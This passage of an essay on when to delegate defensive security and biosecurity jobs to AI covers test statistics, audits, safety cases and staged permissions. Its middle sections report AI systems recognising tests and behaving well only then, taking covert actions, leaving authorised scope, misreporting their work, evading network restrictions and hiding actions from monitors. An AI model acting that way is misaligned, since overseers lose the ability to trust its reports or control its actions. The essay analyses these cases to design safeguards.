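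None of these orders is simply correct. Ranking by urgency leaves out the harm that delegation can do, and would put the most dangerous job in the table first. Ranking by protection per unit of risk includes that harm, but depends on estimates that nobody can make precisely. If the laptop responder were easier to hijack than its owner thought, and its expected loss were 4 instead of 2, its ratio would fall to 75 and proved code would return to first place. Because expected loss is an average, this ranking also needs a separate limit on the worst case.

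Arbital's *Minimality principle* suggests another order. It recommends the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may not be the plan with the fewest risky-looking actions. This can reverse the order of two jobs even when dominance decides it. In the main table, judging an attacker's intentions scores no higher than shutting down central servers on any factor. But judging intentions requires a good model of human minds, which an AI could also use to manipulate people, whereas a fairly simple program can decide to shut down a server. The principle is hard to apply because nobody can yet list an AI's dangerous thoughts, but it is a useful reminder that a job can develop an AI's abilities as well as use them.

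An organisation can use more than one of these orders. It can use required alignment to decide which jobs it may delegate at all, and protection per unit of risk to decide which of those gets its limited reviewers first. If the organisation in the example tolerates an expected loss of no more than 1 from any job, it has to begin with proved code, even though isolating laptops gives more protection per unit of risk. It could then make the laptop job acceptable by limiting how many machines the AI may isolate in an hour, if this cuts the expected loss from 2 to 1.

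## What evidence would justify delegating each job

An organisation that limits how many laptops an AI may isolate still has to find out whether the limit cuts the expected loss from 2 to 1. It can estimate c in the loss formula by planting faults in the AI's output and counting how many the check catches, and estimate p by counting how often the AI produces harmful output. Good evidence about the check is enough for some jobs, but others need evidence about the AI that nobody yet knows how to collect.

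### Testing the check and testing the AI

For proved code, the owner can learn nearly everything that matters by attacking the check. Testers can submit false proofs, try to change the verdict the checker prints, and delete clauses from the specification to see whether reviewers notice. If the check passes these tests, the owner can use code from an AI they know almost nothing about, provided that the AI works on an isolated machine and the specification rules out the harms that matter.

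Active defence has no check that testers could attack in the same way. Officials can examine the plan for an operation, but the harm depends on what the AI does inside an unfamiliar machine and on who relies on that machine. An operator could build a practice network, hide a clinic's server among the criminals' servers, and see whether the safeguards keep the AI away from it. This test would be worth running, but it would cover only the bystanders somebody thought to include. In a real operation, the operator might never hear about the clinic, so they would never learn that the estimate of c was wrong.

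An operator who can't rely on the check has to rely on p being very small. People usually try to show that p is very small by running the AI many times and finding no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose each output is harmful with probability p, and one output tells us nothing about the next. The chance of seeing no harmful output in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

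(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would do this less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the three failure rates from the first section.

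| Check available | Highest permitted p | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 99.9 per cent of harmful outputs | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| Catches 90 per cent | 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| None | 0.000001 | 3 million |

A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a tester who planned 3,000 trials and saw one failure would have needed about 4,700 to reach the planned bound.

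The same rule applies to the check. If it catches all 30 planted faults, it probably misses no more than one in ten, and catching all 3,000 out of 3,000 supports a miss rate of no more than one in a thousand. An owner with a good check can therefore meet the same standard with 3,000 trials of the AI and 3,000 of the check as with 3 million trials of the AI alone. But the planted faults have to resemble real ones, so someone who is trying to beat the check should write some of them.

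### Where testing runs out

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, is about software that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years.

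Fixing each bug as it appears would take too long to reach the required standard, because the common bugs appear early and the rare ones remain. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli re-examine, a program still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its developers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1 per cent after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

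*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that a failure-free test alone justifies little confidence beyond the length of the test. If an observer knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, then on the paper's assumptions they should expect an even chance of failure within the next 1,000 hours. To expect a million failure-free hours after that test, they must have expected close to a million before it began. For a bridge, that earlier expectation could come from a well-tested theory of how bridges behave, but nobody has such a theory for large AI models.

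Most defensive jobs don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and three million trials are practical if a computer can run and score them. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test took a tenth of a second, testers could establish even that one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days for a system that receives one input a month. They add that somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right. A computer can do this for DNA sequences that people have already classified. If an analyst needs ten minutes to judge a threat assessment, judging three million would take about 300 years of full-time work.

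### Why a clean record is weaker for an AI

The rule of three holds only if the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can rule this out. A new version of a model changes far more than a repair does. An owner who replaced the model every two months would need to run 5,000 trials a day to complete 300,000 before the next replacement.

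Developers sometimes compare a new model with an old one instead of assessing it from scratch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a sensible use of earlier work, but any mistake in the judgement about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Two models with similar abilities may still behave differently in a critical situation.

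The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for very long tasks, it failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. The company explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take an unwanted action. A clean record on one-hour tasks is therefore poor evidence about tasks that last a week.

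Trials may also not be independent. A tester who runs 30 scenarios 100 times each has 3,000 results, but if the AI nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, they are worth little more than 30 trials. The bound on p is then about 0.1 instead of 0.001. Using several AIs doesn't remove the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 separately written versions of one program each received a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail.

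A long test may not reveal this dependence. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if two actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the system was about a thousand times safer than it was.

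### AIs that recognise tests

Unlike ordinary software, an AI can notice that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training models not to hide what they were doing. The training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore have applied only to tests.

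Such recognition can make a large clean sample much less informative. Suppose an AI recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 300 are then evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, and the tester wouldn't know which 300. The bound on p rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

Later measurements have not settled how often models recognise that they are being tested. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic found the model mentioned being in a test more often than its recent predecessors did. Results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that those results were wrong. Both measurements may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

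OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer could accidentally make this measure unreliable by penalising a model during training for writing "this looks like a test", because the model might learn to stop writing it while still recognising tests. OpenAI therefore also recommends that the automated graders used in training not see a model's reasoning.

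More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI based one simulation for GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Even if the model had failed none of them and the tasks had been independent, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about one in 18,000. That would be low enough for a job with a strong check, but far too high for disrupting attackers' systems.

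### Two verdicts on one model

OpenAI concluded from its own evaluations that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But in the simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute described earlier, Astra left its scope to complete attacks much more often than Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes continued after the institute had told it that anything not on the list of targets was out of bounds. In some cases it reasoned that an action was outside the scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or no rule expressly forbade it.

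Both results could be right, since OpenAI's simulation used ordinary coding work and the institute's used cyberattacks. The institute accepts that Astra may have suspected it was in a simulation, which could have made it more likely to attack. An owner who wants an AI to patch code should probably give more weight to OpenAI's result, and one who wants it to act against attackers should give more weight to the institute's. The claim that an AI "stays within scope" is too broad to be sufficient grounds for delegating either job.

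### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user, and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

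Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect and was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence can conflict with restraint, because an AI that looks for a way around every obstacle may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

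The decision is good evidence that a developer can detect common failures of scope and honesty before release, and will sometimes act on them at a commercial cost. The same tests would probably miss rare failures, so the decision is no evidence about those. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as a significant step forward in alignment, which shows why an owner should not assume that a verdict on one version holds for the next.

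OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model generally, which would let users give it almost any work. The decision could be different for a single job. Inaccurate accounts of its own work would rule the model out for analysing threats, but they would do little harm if it were writing code that is proved correct, as long as the owner had strong evidence that the model could not leave its machine.

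### Audits, monitors and interpretability

In an alignment audit, auditors search a model for bad aims or behaviour instead of counting its failures in ordinary work. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can help them because it does not depend on what the model writes. Developers can test both methods by planting a fault in a model, much as they would plant one in a patch.

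Anthropic published such an experiment in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find it. Three succeeded, using interpretability, searches of the training data and other methods. The fourth, which could not examine the model's internal workings or its training data, failed. This was encouraging, but even a method that fails more than half the time could succeed three times out of three, and all the teams examined the same model. A real model's bad aims might also be harder to find than ones that people put there on purpose.

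People can also audit the safeguards around a model. In October 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that Bun and other widely used programs rely on.

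These audits found real weaknesses, which makes them more useful than a clean report would have been, but neither could rule out others.

Monitoring provides evidence while the AI works. On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped, according to Mint. That was fast enough for a slow failure, but an AI inside a criminal's server could do irreversible damage in much less time, so a monitor with the same delays would hardly reduce that job's risk.

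### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases and that people are now debating how to write them for advanced AI. Safety cases fit the idea of required alignment well because each must name a particular use, and a model may have a convincing case for one job and none for another.

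For an AI that flags DNA orders, the company could make a short case that doesn't depend on the AI's aims. It would claim that the AI can't clear an order the ordinary software has flagged, and support this with the permission settings and the results of a team that tried to get around them. For an AI that clears orders alone, the company would have to argue that the AI almost never lets a dangerous order through on purpose, and nothing described so far would support that claim.

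In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and sabotage its own evaluations. The sketches were useful because they assumed the developer could not rule out deception. Good test results are then weak evidence, and the safety case needs evidence that holds even if the model is trying to undermine it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any training run for an advanced model that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the proposal, gives some of the details:

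- Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run.
- The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.
- If nobody acknowledged a serious alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

The proposal covered only training, but by 18 November OpenAI had extended the approach to later stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at first, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gains access. The same order is reasonable for defensive jobs.

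All of these reviewers work for the developer, which loses money if they refuse approval. A veto is worth more if someone outside can see the evidence and check that the developer has fixed what reviewers found. The quality of the argument matters too. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that engineers combined test results, good practice and past success informally and often unconvincingly. They also found that even combining them rigorously added less confidence than people expected. A safety case makes the weak steps in an argument easier to find, though it doesn't fix them.

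Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed that every company should prove its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models. Still, an owner could adopt the basic rule for a single job and review every permission again when a much more capable model arrives.

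### Granting authority one action at a time

Owners need a way to turn this evidence into permissions. The Security Autonomy Matrix, a framework for teams that use AI in computer security, uses a table with one row for each kind of work. Each row records how freely the AI may act, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible and when to review the decision. The AI needs separate permissions to read, change, send, spend and delete, because a mistaken deletion can be permanent, unlike a mistaken read, which changes nothing.

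The town council from the section on intrusions might fill in a row like this. The entries are invented.

| Decision | Entry for isolating laptops |
|---|---|
| Freedom to act | The AI reads logs and isolates up to ten laptops an hour alone. It needs approval to reconnect one, and it may not delete anything. |
| Accountable person | The head of IT security, with a named deputy |
| Where a person intervenes | The engineer on duty can reverse any isolation and must approve any beyond the limit |
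| Remaining harm | A hijacker gets the wrong laptops isolated, or a social worker can't reach a file for an hour |
| Review | After 90 days, or immediately if the model changes, the AI exceeds its limit or it misses a planted intrusion |

The AI would earn this authority in stages. At first it would only advise, while the council compared its advice with what staff did. It would then act with approval, then alone within limits, and perhaps eventually alone with checks afterwards. The step from approval to acting alone increases its authority the most, because no one would then review a decision before it took effect. Earlier evidence is also weakest at this step, since an AI with bad aims would have had good reason to behave well while someone approved each action.

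In August 2026, OpenAI similarly kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and test its safeguards.

A small organisation will collect evidence slowly. With 200 alerts a year, the council would need 15 years to reach 3,000 trials, so it would have to share results with other councils that use the same model in the same way. It would also have to set a low limit on isolations, so that each failure does little enough harm for a few hundred trials to be enough.

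An expiry date ensures that a permission doesn't continue just because nobody has reconsidered it. Under the framework, an AI that was allowed to act alone needs approval to act once the date passes, until the accountable person renews the permission. The council should set the expiry for a time when somebody will be on duty. Otherwise, an intruder could go unstopped at 2.10 a.m. because nobody is there to approve the AI's response.

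Withdrawing authority after staff have reversed two of the AI's actions in three months makes sense for deleting email, but not for isolating laptops. Isolating a laptop is worthwhile on a 2 per cent suspicion, so most isolations will be false alarms and staff will often reverse them. The council should instead withdraw authority for failures that an honest, careful AI would rarely commit, such as trying to change its own limits or omitting an action from its report. It can withdraw authority after one such failure and require hundreds of clean trials before restoring it, since withdrawal usually does much less harm than a hijacked responder.

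### Minimum evidence for each job

The table lists the authority to give the AI first in each job and the minimum evidence that would justify it. It assumes the safeguards in the job profiles are in place and someone has tested whether the AI can escape from its machine. The numbers are illustrative and come from the rule of three.

| Job | First authority to grant | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
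| Writing code with a proof | Supply code that goes into use once the proof passes | The checker rejects every planted false proof, outsiders fail to alter the verdict, and reviewers notice clauses missing from the specification. |
| Patching and rewriting code | Propose small patches | Hidden tests and human review catch all of 30 planted faults, some by an author trying to beat them. |
| Finding new flaws | Search a copy of the code offline | Another developer's model, scanning the same code, finds no serious flaw that the AI left out. |
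| Improving DNA screening software | Run a new version beside the old one | A person can confirm from the code that the new version can only add flags. |
| Flagging DNA orders | Add flags | Attempts to remove a flag fail, and a trial shows that staff can handle the extra ones. |
| Clearing DNA orders alone | Release exact repeats of orders that a person has cleared | Ordinary records confirm each repeat, and blind test orders fail to exploit the exception. |
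| Proposing vaccine molecules | Submit designs to a laboratory | People approve every sequence before anyone makes it, and the designer has no control over the trials. |
| Running an automated laboratory | Make approved, harmless molecules | The equipment refuses every unapproved sequence in tests, and a second laboratory reproduces a sample of the results. |
| Choosing what enters trials | Rank candidates, with one place reserved for a human choice | The AI ranks past candidates well when it cannot know how they turned out. |
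| Summarising threat reports | Summarise, while readers keep the originals | People read 300 rejected reports at random and find none that mattered. |
| Forecasting threats | Supply one forecast among several | It has a scored record on similar questions, with rare and severe events counted separately. |
| Judging intent or responsibility | Give a second opinion after people have written theirs | It does well on unpublished cases with false clues, and swapping the countries' names does not change its answers. |
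| Narrow actions in an intrusion | Isolate a few listed machines an hour | Planted log entries fail to push it past its limits, and staff reverse every action in a rehearsal. |
| Wide actions in an intrusion | Recommend only | In rehearsals, staff see the original evidence in time and reject planted bad advice. |
| Removing malware | Help write a fixed command that people send | The command runs on 3,000 varied test machines without damage. |
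| Disrupting attackers' systems | Analyse targets offline, with no access to them | No available evidence justifies access. For analysis, people confirm each target from other sources. |

A removal command that has run three thousand times without causing damage could still damage one machine in a thousand, the rate in the earlier PlugX example. The operator should therefore exclude hospitals unless it can test their systems separately.

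The evidence for delegating proved code is almost entirely about the check. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected that proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they thought no such problems existed yet. The verified certificate checkers described earlier suggest that a few now do. For delegating judgments of responsibility, most of the evidence is about the AI, and it is so limited that the first grant lets the AI make no decisions.

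The last row could change if people learned to measure restraint in conditions that an AI could not tell from real ones, or to confirm it from the model's internal workings. No number of additional clean results from the present tests would be enough.

### Whether success in one job counts towards the next

Littlewood and Strigini analyse a similar question about methods of writing software. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, they put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). By this formula, an AI that has done well in five jobs would have a one in seven chance of failing in the sixth, which is far too high for clearing DNA orders. Even that figure assumes that the sixth job resembles the other five.

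When a strong checker screens an AI's work, a good record is weaker evidence that the AI can be trusted. If an AI's proved code has caused no harm for a year, the checker may be the only reason. The rejected submissions are better evidence about the AI. An AI that repeatedly tried to insert false assumptions or change the specification should not move on to patching code that is protected only by tests. A year without such attempts is mildly encouraging, but an AI that knew about the checker may have held back because it knew they would fail.

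Bad results carry over from one job to another more easily than good ones. If an AI conceals an action in one job, every job that depends on its honest reports becomes riskier, but if it reports honestly, it has shown only that it does so under those conditions. Some good results carry over when two jobs test the same trait. An AI that ignores hidden instructions in threat reports is somewhat more likely to ignore them in server logs, though an intruder who can watch its reactions may try harder.

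Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers in other fields build trust by changing each new design only slightly. An owner can expand an AI's authority in similarly small steps. An AI that has isolated laptops well might next be allowed to suspend ordinary accounts, which needs similar evidence and is just as easy to reverse. Shutting down the central server is too different from isolating laptops for that record to count for much.

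Evidence about the people and the checks often stays valid longer than evidence about the AI. Engineers who caught planted faults in last year's patches will probably catch similar faults in a new model's patches, unless the new model is much better at hiding them or produces more patches than the engineers can read.
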